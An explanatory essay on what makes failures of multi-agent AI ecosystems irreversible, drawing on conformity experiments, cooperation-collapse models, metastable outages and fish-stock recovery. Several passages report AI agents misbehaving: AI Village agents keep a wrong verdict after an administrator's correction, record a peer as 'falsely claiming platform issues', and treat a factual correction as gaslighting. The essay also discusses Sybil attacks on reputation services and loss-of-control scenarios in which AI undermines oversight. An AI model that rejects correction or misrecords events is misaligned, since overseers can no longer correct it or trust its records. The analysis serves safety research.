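# Conditions that would make the failure of an AI agent ecosystem irreversible

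## What an AI ecosystem failure is and what makes one irreversible

An AI agent ecosystem is a population of AI agents that belong to different owners and interact with one another or depend on the same infrastructure. An AI agent combines a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, with software that lets it pursue a task in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from other AI systems. A program that checks a stockroom, places an order, reads the supplier's reply and then tries another supplier is an agent, while a chatbot that answers one question is not.

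Two agents are linked if the output of one can change what the other does. The link may be a message, a payment or a file that both can edit. Agents also share infrastructure, such as services that score each agent's past conduct and registries that list available tools. Two agents that never exchange a message can affect each other through this infrastructure, so a fault in one registry can reach firms that have no dealings with one another.

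By the middle of 2026, most companies still used agents mainly for internal work that staff can check and for narrow customer-facing jobs behind strict limits, according to Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. They had not yet seen a firm deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. Purchasing is further along. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set bounds, although in August people still negotiated for the suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) described agents that already close deals at scale while companies work out how much authority to give them. By November, a cross-border deal between an agent from Russia and an agent from India had been announced, as Osipov (2026) reported in the Russian article *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили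 сделку*.

### How agents fail together

A collective failure is harm that comes from how agents interact and can't be explained by any single agent's fault. Reid and colleagues give the example of an energy or insurance market with a few sellers and many shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly. The shopping agents all respond to the cut by moving their users to that seller, which raises its price to cope with the surge. The agents then move everyone to the next cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. The market is unstable even though each agent has found its user the best price.

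A test of any one of these agents would find nothing wrong. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that an organisation of agents can fail even when each agent behaves exactly as people intend, and that past a certain stage, correcting individual agents no longer restores the system's balance. Repairs must then be made to the system rather than to individual agents, but the failure is not necessarily permanent. For example, a rule that delays every switch of seller might calm the market.

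Some collective failures end by themselves. If a team of agents shares a daily allowance of requests to an outside service, the agents can use it up by noon and halt all their work, but the allowance resets the next day. Other failures have lasting effects. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a group chat and work eight hours a day. During a game with hidden saboteurs, the agents voted out one agent, Claude Code, after it suffered a technical failure. The next day an administrator told them that the failure had been genuine. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one agent's memory file later recorded Claude Code as "falsely claiming platform issues". The incident is a real case of a wrong verdict surviving a correction of the facts, but it doesn't show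 how often this happens, because the Village is closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment and the stakes in a game are low.

### Who can reach the agents

How hard a collective failure is to repair depends a good deal on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues at the research organisation Gradient Institute, writing for the Australian government, sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents in the system share.

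Under singular governance one organisation deploys every agent. It can change their permissions, stop them or restore an earlier version on its own authority.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they either negotiate among themselves or take from a platform. Each organisation controls only its own agents. This leads to what Reid and colleagues call "cross-boundary irreversibility": once an agent has committed its owner to something, or sent data to another organisation, the owner cannot undo the step alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute clause or a court, all of which work at human speed. The term covers both commitments such as orders, which the parties can agree to cancel, and disclosures of data, which they cannot reverse because nobody can make the recipient forget what the data contained.

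Open environments have no central authority. Agents deal with unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, and common rules apply only to participants who choose to adopt them. No single operator can halt a failure that spreads through a shared registry or identity service, and according to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to prepare for one. Agents have also built some of this infrastructure. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of agent tool servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

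A firm can move from one tier to another without noticing. If it builds a service for human customers and one of them sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent the firm does not govern.

### An example network

An invented case illustrates the later tests. The ordering agents of 40 hospitals buy medicines and supplies from the selling agents of 200 suppliers, so there are 8,000 possible buyer-seller pairs. The agents come from five vendors but run on only two families of language model. They all find their tools, such as price lists and order forms, in one shared registry and look up one another's records in one reputation service. Each hospital holds seven days of stock. The owners have accepted the terms of the registry and the reputation service, so the network belongs to the federated tier, and each owner controls only its own agents.

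An AI agent ecosystem can fail even when no agent malfunctions. For example, a burst of false complaints to a reputation service could lower scores across the network. Every agent has a sensible instruction to refuse business with badly rated partners, but the service counts each refused order as a failed deal, so scores fall further. Within a day, the agents could stop accepting each other's orders even though the warehouses are full.

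The weak points in this story are real. Reid and colleagues describe the Sybil attack, in which one party registers many identities that vouch for one another, and the same method works for complaints. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. The two model families matter because similar models tend to fail alike. Kim and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Five vendors therefore provide less variety than one would expect.

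### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People call a failure irreversible for three reasons. It may be impossible to undo, as when a patient has died or the only copy of a record is gone. It may be possible to undo, but only with more resources than anyone will commit. Or the repair may be feasible but come only after the delay itself has caused permanent harm.

A failure that is merely too expensive to repair is not irreversible in the strict sense, because people can change their decision not to pay. A health ministry that refuses to pay for a repair on Monday may agree on Friday. Cost still matters because arguing over who pays takes time, and the delay can make the repair come too late.

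Lists of irreversible harms often mix permanent harms with ones that can be offset or slowly undone. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) groups together irreversible agent actions on physical systems, financial accounts and legal standing. A robot's injury to a person may well be permanent. A wrong payment cannot be erased, but a compensating action, such as a refund, can usually offset it. A court might take months to unwind a contract that an agent signed without authority. The buyer can tolerate that delay if the contract is for office furniture, but not if it is for a hospital's oxygen.

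The same mixture appears in a prominent definition of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of general-purpose AI backed by more than 30 countries, applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which describes what people know at the time, and a path that is unclear at first may become obvious days later. The newer wording is better because it describes the difficulty itself, but "extremely costly" and "impossible" call for different judgments.

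Calling recovery "extremely costly" requires estimating its cost and judging whether it is worth it, so two people who agree on every fact can still disagree. Calling it "impossible" means that no repairer could achieve it with any budget, which one failed attempt does not establish. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that governments need plans to contain the incident, remove the threat and recover in the extremely costly cases. He argues that response plans are useless in the impossible cases, and that the only worthwhile work is to make changes beforehand that would make recovery extremely costly instead of impossible, such as installing physical, human-operated shutdown controls for energy infrastructure.

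The definition also fits the hospital case imperfectly. It comes from a section of the 2026 edition on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. That section leaves aside passive loss of control, which comes from over-reliance. It reports that the systems of early 2026 showed only early signs of the abilities needed for active loss of control, but the hospital failure requires none of those abilities. Gruetzemacher's category of accidental loss of control fits more closely, since it includes groups of agents that interact too fast for people to intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. This describes the hospitals well, because they have lost the power to order supplies and nothing else has gained it.

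A failure's severity does not determine whether it can be reversed, since a grave failure may be over within a day and a minor one may be permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades incidents by both severity and persistence.

### The repair deadline

None of these definitions includes a time limit, which often determines whether the failure of a service people depend on is irreversible. The repair deadline is how long people or institutions can go without a service before the loss becomes permanent. The repair time runs from the start of the failure until the service works again, including the hours or weeks people take to notice the fault, agree on a remedy, carry it out and restart. If the repair time is longer than the deadline, the failure is irreversible in the sense that repair comes too late. An impossible repair is the extreme case, in which the repair time never ends.

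The deadline for recovery depends much more on the people waiting for the service than on the software. A ten-day outage in a network that orders stationery is a nuisance. The same outage in the hospital network would last three days longer than the supplies, even with the same cause and remedy. The deadline there is roughly seven days, because patients who go without treatment can die or suffer lasting injury.

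Hospitals can extend this deadline. If they have S days of stock, use a share c of their normal daily amount, and still receive a share d of that amount by other means, the stock lasts S / (c − d) days. With 7 days of stock, normal use and no deliveries, it lasts 7 / (1 − 0) = 7 days. If staff can arrange half the usual deliveries by telephone, it lasts 7 / (1 − 0.5) = 14 days. If the hospitals also postpone operations and cut their use to 80%, it lasts 7 / (0.8 − 0.5), or about 23 days. Once deliveries match consumption, the deadline disappears, so a failure can become reversible without any progress on the repair.

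The formula treats stock as uniform, but some items run out before others, so the deadline depends on which item that patients cannot do without runs out first. Repair times are just as uncertain. It makes sense to compare pessimistic estimates of the repair time and the deadline, because an optimistic mistake may be impossible to correct. The remedy can also bring the deadline closer. Gruetzemacher warns that containing a large incident, for example by shutting down networks or power, can itself wreck supply chains.

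### Four conditions that can defeat a repair

Four conditions can make repair take longer than the deadline allows or make it impossible. Any one of them is enough, and they can reinforce each other.

The most direct cause of irreversibility is the loss of recovery capacity, meaning the tools, data, people, authority and trust that a repair needs. A failure can take away any of these. Somebody must be able to stop the agents, and the agents must then act on the correction. Kozobarich reports that the Village agents once spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, and when people told them it did not exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting.

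Physical damage is the clearest condition that would make a failure irreversible. Engineers can restore software from a backup, but not a patient or a ruined machine. People disagree about whether a purely digital failure could ever be permanent for a whole civilisation.

A new self-sustaining arrangement is harder to recognise, because everything in it may appear to work. Reid and colleagues note that informal patterns among agents become hard to change once enough agents follow them. They also describe how agents with a good reputation attract more business, which further improves their reputation, whatever the quality of their work. If such a pattern persists after its original cause has gone, the system shows hysteresis. Gruetzemacher is more hopeful about accidental failures and expects their dynamics to stop when somebody breaks the links between the systems. That may be right, but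 stopping the dynamics does not necessarily restore the service. For example, cutting the links in a hospital network could stop the failure from getting worse but leave the network unable to deliver any services.

The last condition is the loss of shared infrastructure. Hospitals and suppliers may all come through the failure with their own systems intact but have no common registry or reputation record for dealing with one another. Reid and colleagues expect such core infrastructure to be cheaper to build while agent ecosystems are forming, and expensive or impossible to add once large populations of agents depend on the existing infrastructure. In the example network, the reputation service is still running on the first evening, but its scores are worthless, and 240 owners would have to agree on which earlier copy to trust.

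## Does the failure continue after its cause is removed?

Some failures end when their cause is removed. If the hospital network's reputation scores rose again once the false complaints stopped, nothing would need repair, and the judge would only have to ask whether they would recover before the hospitals ran out of stock. Other failures sustain themselves. In the example network, the agents would still refuse to trade even if the operators deleted all the false complaints, because their own refusals keep the scores low.

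### A ball in a landscape

A failure can continue after its cause is removed if the system has two stable states, like a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The ball's position is the state of the system, and one valley is normal operation. After a small push, the ball rolls back. A push over the ridge leaves it in the other valley, where it stays after the pushing stops. This dependence on past events as well as present conditions is called hysteresis, and the move between valleys is called a regime shift. Ecologists use this model for lakes and fish stocks. It also fits technology standards that users cannot easily leave and skills that people lose when machines do the work.

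Real systems also shake a little all the time. In a shallow valley, the shaking will eventually throw the ball back over the ridge, so the state is long-lived but temporary. Physicists call such a state metastable. An absorbing state is more like a pit too deep for any amount of shaking to free the ball. The system never leaves it on its own, although somebody outside may still be able to lift the ball out. An absorbing failure is therefore irreversible only if people can't undo it even when they try.

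Some systems have only one stable state. If that state is normal operation, the system returns to it once any disturbance ends, however long the disturbance lasted. If that state is failure, the system fails again after every rescue, so people have to change its rules to restore normal operation.

### Agents that follow the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, looked for a second stable state in groups of AI agents. Each group had 50 copies of one language model, and each copy started with one of two opposing opinions, such as "cats" and "dogs" or "globalism" and "nationalism". At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of every other agent's opinion and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents kept no memory of earlier steps. The study covered nine models and 100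 pairs of opinions.

Let m be the number of agents that support opinion A minus the number that support B, divided by the size of the group. It runs from −1, when everyone supports B, to +1, when everyone supports A. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent picked A fitted one formula:

P(m) = (tanh[b(m + h)] + 1) / 2

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. The number b measures conformity. At b = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose A or B, and as b grows it follows the majority more reliably. The number h measures the model's own bias and is positive if the model leans towards A. With h = 0.1, an agent is undecided when B leads by 55 to 45.

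Each update pulls m towards 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[b(m + h)]. On average, then, the group stops moving where

m = tanh[b(m + h)]

With b = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions, at m of about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93, which in a group of 100 mean about 99, 40 and 3 or 4 supporters of A. The outer two are valleys and the middle one is the ridge. A group that starts with 45 supporters of A tends to climb to 99, while one that starts with 35 tends to sink to 3 or 4. Every agent in both groups leans towards A and would pick it about 60% of the time if shown an evenly divided group, but agents in the trapped group pick it only about 3.5% of the time.

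The trap exists only if conformity is strong enough relative to bias. As h grows, the ridge moves towards the valley on the unfavoured side until the two merge and the valley disappears. At that point the curve only touches the line m, so its slope there, b(1 − m²), equals 1. Solving for h gives the boundary:

h_c = √(1 − 1/b) − (1/b) artanh √(1 − 1/b)

When conformity b is 2, the threshold bias is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group with a bias below 0.27 can get stuck on the side it does not favour, while a group with a stronger bias always returns to the side it favours. If b is 1 or less, a group cannot get stuck, whatever its bias.

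By this measure, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B conformed less and had fewer such pairs. De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary by starting groups deep on the wrong side, with ten runs for each of 20 random pairs per model. Groups below the boundary stayed on the wrong side, and groups above it returned.

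They call the trapped state "misaligned", meaning only that the group holds the opposite view to the one it would reach from an even start. The term doesn't imply that this view is worse.

### How many agents it takes to flip a group, and to free it

In the same study, De Marzo and colleagues added steadfast agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 and later withdrew them. On a question about how to classify gender, 35 steadfast agents flipped the opinion of a group of Gemma agents, and it stayed flipped after the steadfast agents left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group went back to renewables even after 225 steadfast agents had joined and left.

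They also raised and lowered the number of steadfast agents in small increments and found that the group flipped at different points on the way up and on the way down. This is weaker evidence than the runs that stayed flipped. They held each level for 50 steps, and if a step is one agent's update, as in the rest of the experiment, each agent had about one chance to react before the level changed again, so part of the gap between the two points could be ordinary delay.

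The abstract describes such a shift as irreversible, but the study's own formulas show that a push in the other direction undoes it. If z is the number of steadfast agents per ordinary agent and s is +1 or −1 according to the side they take, the resting points become

m = tanh[b(m + h)] + z(s − m)

where m now counts the steadfast agents too. With b = 2 and h = 0.1, it takes about 28 steadfast agents for every 100 ordinary ones to force the group onto the side it does not favour. To free it takes about 11, because the agents' own bias helps. Those 11 can leave once the group has crossed the ridge. So a group that would never recover alone might recover within a few rounds if somebody is able to add 11 agents that the others can see. Anyone who can do this to rescue the group can also do it to attack the group, so an open door makes the failure both easier to cause and easier to reverse.

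In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), populations of agents decided whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Adversarial agents shifted the population's decisions, but after they were removed, the average moved back towards its original level, even when the pressure had lasted thirty rounds. This fits a system with only one stable state. The result may differ from that of the experiments where agents chose between two slogans because a security alert gives an agent some evidence to weigh against the majority, while a choice between slogans gives it none.

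*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a system whose only stable state is the undesirable one. Groups of language models that talked for 200 rounds drifted towards a narrow range of content. Inserting unrelated passages into the agents' prompts at regular intervals moved the conversation away from that content for a while, but it then returned. There were only three such runs. The passages also never entered the agents' stored memory, so changing that memory might have had a longer-lasting effect.

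### Agents that stop offering to cooperate

The trapped agents in De Marzo's groups still see one another, and a few still choose the other option. A trap is harder to escape when agents stop producing the evidence that could change their minds. *Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (Vazquez, 2026) analyses this kind of trap mathematically. Its model describes how people schedule joint activities and contains no language models, but a trading agent could easily follow the same rule as the agents in the model.

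At every step, two agents each choose between doing a private task, whose value x varies between 0 and 1, and offering to join a shared task. The shared task happens only if both offer at the same step, and then each earns R. An agent that offers alone gets x minus a penalty c. Each agent keeps a running estimate p of how often its partner takes part, giving most weight to recent steps. The memory time is roughly how many steps back the estimate reaches.

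Offering pays if pR + (1 − p)(x − c) is more than x. Rearranged, the agent should offer only when

x < R − c(1 − p)/p

Vazquez's main runs used R = 0.8428 and c = 0.35. With those values the right-hand side falls to zero when p is about 0.29, and an agent whose estimate is lower than that has no reason to offer. Its partner then observes no offers, lowers its own estimate and also stops. Neither agent now sees anything that would raise its estimate, so the state is absorbing. *MeshHeal* (2026) identifies the same problem in networks of language-model agents that route work around unreliable peers. A network that bypasses an agent gets no new evidence that the agent has recovered.

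To make recovery from collapse possible, Vazquez had each agent offer at random on 1% of steps, whatever its estimate. Both agents do this on the same step only about once in 10,000 steps. Of 140 runs with identical settings, 93 ended with the agents cooperating, 45 ended in collapse and 2 fell in between. None of the 45 collapsed runs recovered when left alone.

Vazquez then changed one agent halfway through the run so that it could work out that its own offers would raise its partner's estimate. This rescued 16 of the 45 pairs, and changing both agents rescued no more. In other runs of a different length, an agent that looked at most 200 steps ahead rescued just under half of the collapsed pairs. Every collapsed pair recovered when one agent looked 1,000 steps ahead and could commit to a long series of unanswered offers.

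The time an agent must persist is a fixed multiple of the memory time, T. If one agent offers at every step, its partner's estimate rises from zero to 1 − e^(−k/T) after k steps. The partner starts to respond when the estimate passes 29%, after 0.35 memory times. The persistent agent has to continue for 0.74 memory times before its gains cover its losses, and it will start only if it looks at least 1.5 memory times ahead. With a memory of 200 steps, those figures are about 69, 148 and 300 steps. The time required hardly depends on how low the estimate had fallen. The persistent agent also gains less than its partner, since it alone loses from the unanswered offers.

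In the hospital network, the memory time would be the period over which the reputation service averages its scores. If that period is 30 days and the suppliers' agents behave as in the model, a hospital whose agent keeps placing orders regardless of scores would get its first responses after about 10 days, three days after its stock has run out. With a five-day average, the first responses would arrive in less than two days. A longer memory time makes a reputation harder to fake but slower to recover, and the slower recovery may matter more in a network with a short repair deadline.

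Vazquez also varied how agents interpret periods without interaction. When agents could see each other's choices only during an interaction and treated the periods between as refusals, cooperation collapsed if their memory was long. When they left the estimate unchanged during those periods, cooperation survived at every setting tested. The reputation service in the example is worse than the first rule, because it records refusals caused by its own scores as new failures.

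The figures come from a model of pairs. In simulated groups of three or more, cooperation sometimes collapsed even where the equations allowed it to last, because one member's withdrawal could start the collapse. A network of 240 organisations might be more fragile than the pair model suggests.

### Overloads that feed themselves

Self-sustaining failures have long occurred in computer systems without any AI. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gives a common description of them, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) tests it against public incident reports. In a stable state, a system has enough spare capacity to recover from a temporary overload. In a vulnerable state, it handles its normal load but has too little spare capacity to absorb a shock. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, then starts a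 process that creates more work, which keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone.

Operators choose the vulnerable state because it is cheap. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of the traffic, lets the service accept 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails at that rate, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

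The extra work most often comes from retries, in which a program resends a request that wasn't answered in time. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. Clients waited 9 seconds for an answer and retried up to three times. The load then rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, and the queue filled to about 100. A request at the back of the queue waited about 10 seconds, by which time its client had given up and sent another copy, so the server was spending its time on requests that no client was waiting for. The queue was still full 600 seconds after the load returned to 9.5. In another run, they cut the load to 8 requests a second after the spike, which raised the spare capacity from 0.5 to 2 requests a second, and the system recovered quickly.

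This overload is metastable rather than absorbing. Alvaro and colleagues proved that in their mathematical model a full queue eventually drains by chance. The expected time until it drains rises steeply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests, so the service may recover too late for the people who need it.

Huang and colleagues found 22 failures at 11 organisations that continued after their cause was removed. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, in the preceding decade were of this type. Retries kept more than half of the 22 going, and in more than 55% of them engineers had to reduce the load directly. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. These counts are minimums, because many incident reports leave out the detail needed to recognise the pattern.

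AI systems can also prolong a failure by feeding their own unchecked output back to themselves. In *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, van Rooyen (2026) studied pipelines in which output that nobody had time to check returns as new work. If each unchecked output creates on average one or more further tasks, the backlog sustains itself, and cutting the outside load does not end the collapse. Operators must block the unchecked output or reset the system. Van Rooyen observed collapse and delayed recovery in a working pipeline, but the feedback was built into the experiment. How much unchecked output real agent networks send back to themselves has yet to be measured.

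### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, users began to lose access to ChatGPT, Snapchat, Venmo and many other services, as SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reported. The cause was in an AWS data centre cluster in Virginia. The detailed timeline in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* can be used to separate the trigger from the failure that followed.

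DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Automated programs update its entries in the domain name system, the internet's address book. At 11:48 PM Pacific time, a delayed copy of one of these programs overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one, and another copy then deleted the old list as out of date. The database was still running, but programs could not find its address. Engineers had identified the fault by 12:38 AM and restored the addresses by 2:25 AM.

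After the DynamoDB fault ended, customers still could not start new virtual machines, the rented computers on which most cloud services run. A management program must renew its lease on each physical server every few minutes, and it offers customers only servers with a current lease. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases had gradually run out during the fault. At 2:25 AM the program began to renew them all, but there were so many that each attempt timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse".

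The company had no established procedure for recovering from this. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 AM and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 AM. A backlog of network updates then left new machines without working connections, and health checks wrongly took working equipment out of service. New machines started normally again at 10:36 AM, and engineers lifted the last restrictions at 1:50 PM.

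The original fault lasted 2 hours and 37 minutes, and full recovery of the virtual machine service took another 11 hours and 25 minutes. The self-sustaining part of that recovery period, the lease loop, ran for about three hours. Much of the rest went to clearing the backlog and lifting limits cautiously. The engineers did not wait to see whether the loop would end on its own, so the timeline does not show that it would have continued indefinitely. Machines that were already running kept running throughout, so the loop blocked new capacity without destroying existing capacity.

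### Remove the cause and watch

None of the agent experiments settles what a real trading network would do. The agents in De Marzo's groups stated opinions without consequences. A purchasing agent learns whether a delivery arrived, and this information might pull a group out of a false consensus. Every agent in De Marzo's groups also saw every other agent, whereas each agent in a real network deals with a few partners, which could stop a flip from spreading or shelter pockets of it. Each group contained copies of one model, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

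Recovery was probably easier for De Marzo's groups than it would be in practice, because their agents had no memory. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested single agents that keep their conversation history during long scientific tasks. When a planted error affected more than the turn in which it first appeared, the effect lasted to the final turn in 82.9% of cases. A network of agents with stored histories could therefore find it harder to recover than De Marzo's groups did, though errors in one agent's conversation are only indirect evidence about a group.

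Testing the network in question, or a copy of it, is the reliable way to find out. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test on a simulated server that can handle 10 requests a second. The server received 5 requests a second for five minutes, 15 for ten minutes, then 5 again for thirty minutes. It recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests but not when it had room for 150, even though the load had fallen back to half of what it could handle. A full queue of 150 means a wait of 15 seconds, which is longer than the clients' 5-second limit, so they retry. A full queue of 35 keeps the wait to 3.5 seconds, so they have no reason to.

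After the cause is removed, observation must last longer than the longest memory in the system, such as the period over which a reputation service averages its scores. Otherwise slow recovery looks like no recovery. One run is not enough, because the stable state a system ends in depends on chance. In Vazquez's model, 45 of 140 identical runs collapsed, and at that rate three runs in a row would all avoid collapse about 31% of the time. The size of the disturbance also matters, since a network that recovers from 10 false complaints may not recover from 1,000.

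If the network stays down, the operators should continue the drill and look for the smallest intervention that brings it back. For the hospitals, that could mean running copies of the agents with simulated stock, flooding the reputation service with false complaints for a day, deleting the complaints, and then having a few hospitals order regardless of scores. If orders resume on the ninth day, the repair comes too late for a hospital that depends on its seven days of stock, so for that hospital the failure is irreversible. It is reversible for a hospital that can stretch the stock to 14 days with telephone orders.

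## How long does a damaged shared resource take to recover?

A failure can outlast its cause, even when nothing sustains it, because the resource it damaged may recover slowly. The best measurements of recovery time come from fish stocks and lakes, where governments reduced the harm and scientists tracked the recovery for decades. These are commons, resources that many parties use and any of them can degrade. Agent ecosystems also have commons, such as a reputation service or the volunteers who check shared tools.

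### Northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, and the fishery collapsed in the 1990s after a brief recovery in the 1980s, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). In *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL*, Regular, Skanes and colleagues (2025) estimate that the stock held about 4 billion fish from the 1960s to the 1980s. Canada declared a fishing moratorium in 1992. The closure put tens of thousands of people out of work, according to *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance*.

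The spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, kept shrinking until 1995. In 2005 there were about 571 million cod, a seventh of the earlier number. The population then grew by about 15% a year to 3 billion in 2017 and stalled.

Small inshore fisheries continued in most years of the cod moratorium, but since 2004 fishing has removed less than 5% of the cod aged five and over each year. Natural causes have killed far more. In the worst years, around 1992 to 1994, the natural death rate was high enough to kill about nine in ten of these fish within a year, and since 1995 it has averaged more than a third. Scientists do not fully understand the largest swings, but a shortage of food is a big part of the explanation. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and has never returned to its earlier level. The moratorium removed one cause of the collapse, but the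 stock was still short of food.

The Government of Canada (2024) announced the end of the moratorium on northern cod fishing in June 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. Just before the collapse, the quota had been about 240,000 tonnes (The Conversation, *The federal government has lifted the moratorium on northern cod fishing*). The number of fish had not risen since 2017, but scientists had lowered the limit below which they class the stock as critical. In 2021 the spawning stock weighed about 400,000 tonnes by both the old method and the new one, which was 52% of the old limit and 116% of the new one.

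The estimated spawning weight of northern cod has risen since the fishery reopened, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026. Fisheries and Oceans Canada gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone". Managers raised the quota by 55% in June (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026).

The campaign group Oceana Canada disputes the label, and its *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* attributes the new status largely to changed benchmarks. That is partly right, since the government's own scientists warn that repeatedly lowering the benchmarks has made the stock look healthier than it is. But their latest model also shows a 60% increase in two years, which changed benchmarks don't explain. The increase is uncertain, though. The 2025 assessment put that year's spawning stock at about 524,000 tonnes,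 roughly half its level from 1954 to 1970, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod Fishery Recovery*. A year later the scientists lowered that estimate to 449,000 tonnes.

The fishery took 32 years to reopen, and whether the stock has recovered depends on the benchmark. Operators of an agent platform could face the same disagreement about recovery after a failure. They can avoid some of it by recording the platform's normal level of activity beforehand.

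Two neighbouring cod stocks have done worse. Northern Gulf cod have been in the critical zone since 1990 and were at 30% of their limit in 2025, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026). The stock off Newfoundland's south coast has been in that zone since 2000 and was at its lowest level on record in November 2026 (Fagan, 2026, *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*).

### Slow growth and a minimum viable level

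Two simple models of growth separate a slow recovery from a permanent loss. In logistic growth, a small population grows at a steady percentage, and growth slows as the population N approaches the most its environment can support, the capacity K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the growth rate of a very small population. Starting from N₀, the population reaches half of capacity after

t = (1/r) ln(K/N₀ − 1)

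A stock that grows logistically, with an intrinsic growth rate of 20% a year, takes 5 × ln 9, or about 11 years, to recover from 10% to 50% of capacity. Starting from 1%, it takes 5 × ln 99, or about 23 years. Each further tenfold loss adds only 11 or 12 years, so in this model a depleted stock always recovers, though slowly.

The second model adds a minimum viable level A. Below it the population shrinks, for example because scattered fish cannot find mates. Biologists call this the Allee effect:

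dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

Suppose A is 20% of capacity and fishing has pushed the stock to 15%. Even if all fishing then stops, the stock shrinks by about 4% in the first year and faster after that. It falls to 10% of capacity after about 6 years and to 1% after about 22.

People could still rescue the stock by adding fish. If they raised it from 15% to 25% of capacity at the start, it would reach half of capacity in about 8 years. To get it above the minimum, they would need to add just over 5% of capacity at the start, rising to just over 10% six years later.

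### How often depleted fish stocks recover

Hutchings (2000), in *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes*, analysed 90 stocks and found that many populations of cod, flatfish and similar species had recovered little or not at all as much as 15 years after losing 45–99% of their breeding biomass. Herring and related species were a possible exception. Hutchings and Reynolds (2004), in *Marine Fish Population Collapses*, found much the same across more than 230 populations and listed the Allee effect among several possible causes.

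These results do not show that the losses were permanent. In the logistic example, the stock that starts at 1% of capacity is certain to recover, but it has reached only 17% after 15 years. Northern cod were also still scarce 15 years after the moratorium began.

Neubauer et al. (2013) reached a more hopeful result for mild damage. They studied 184 cases in which fish and invertebrate stocks, 153 in all, fell below half of their target biomass, the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. They estimated how long stocks took to return to the target, accounting for those that had not yet done so. An average stock could recover within a decade if managers cut fishing quickly and the stock never fell below a fifth of the target.

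Delay and partial cuts in fishing mostly made recovery less predictable. For fish stocks at 40% of the target, the median predicted recovery took 5 years with no fishing, and the middle half of predictions ranged from 3 to 10 years. With fishing at the highest sustainable rate, the median was 8 years and the middle half ranged from 5 to 27. Many stocks that had already collapsed would probably take several decades to recover. Someone with a fixed repair deadline should plan around the 27-year figure rather than the 8-year median.

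However, *Influence of population decline, fishing, and spawner variability* found that the recovery of collapsed populations did not depend on how lightly people fished them afterwards. This result may differ from that of Neubauer et al. partly because they included milder depletions. After a deep collapse, other obstacles such as missing prey can matter more than the original harm.

### Lakes that stayed murky

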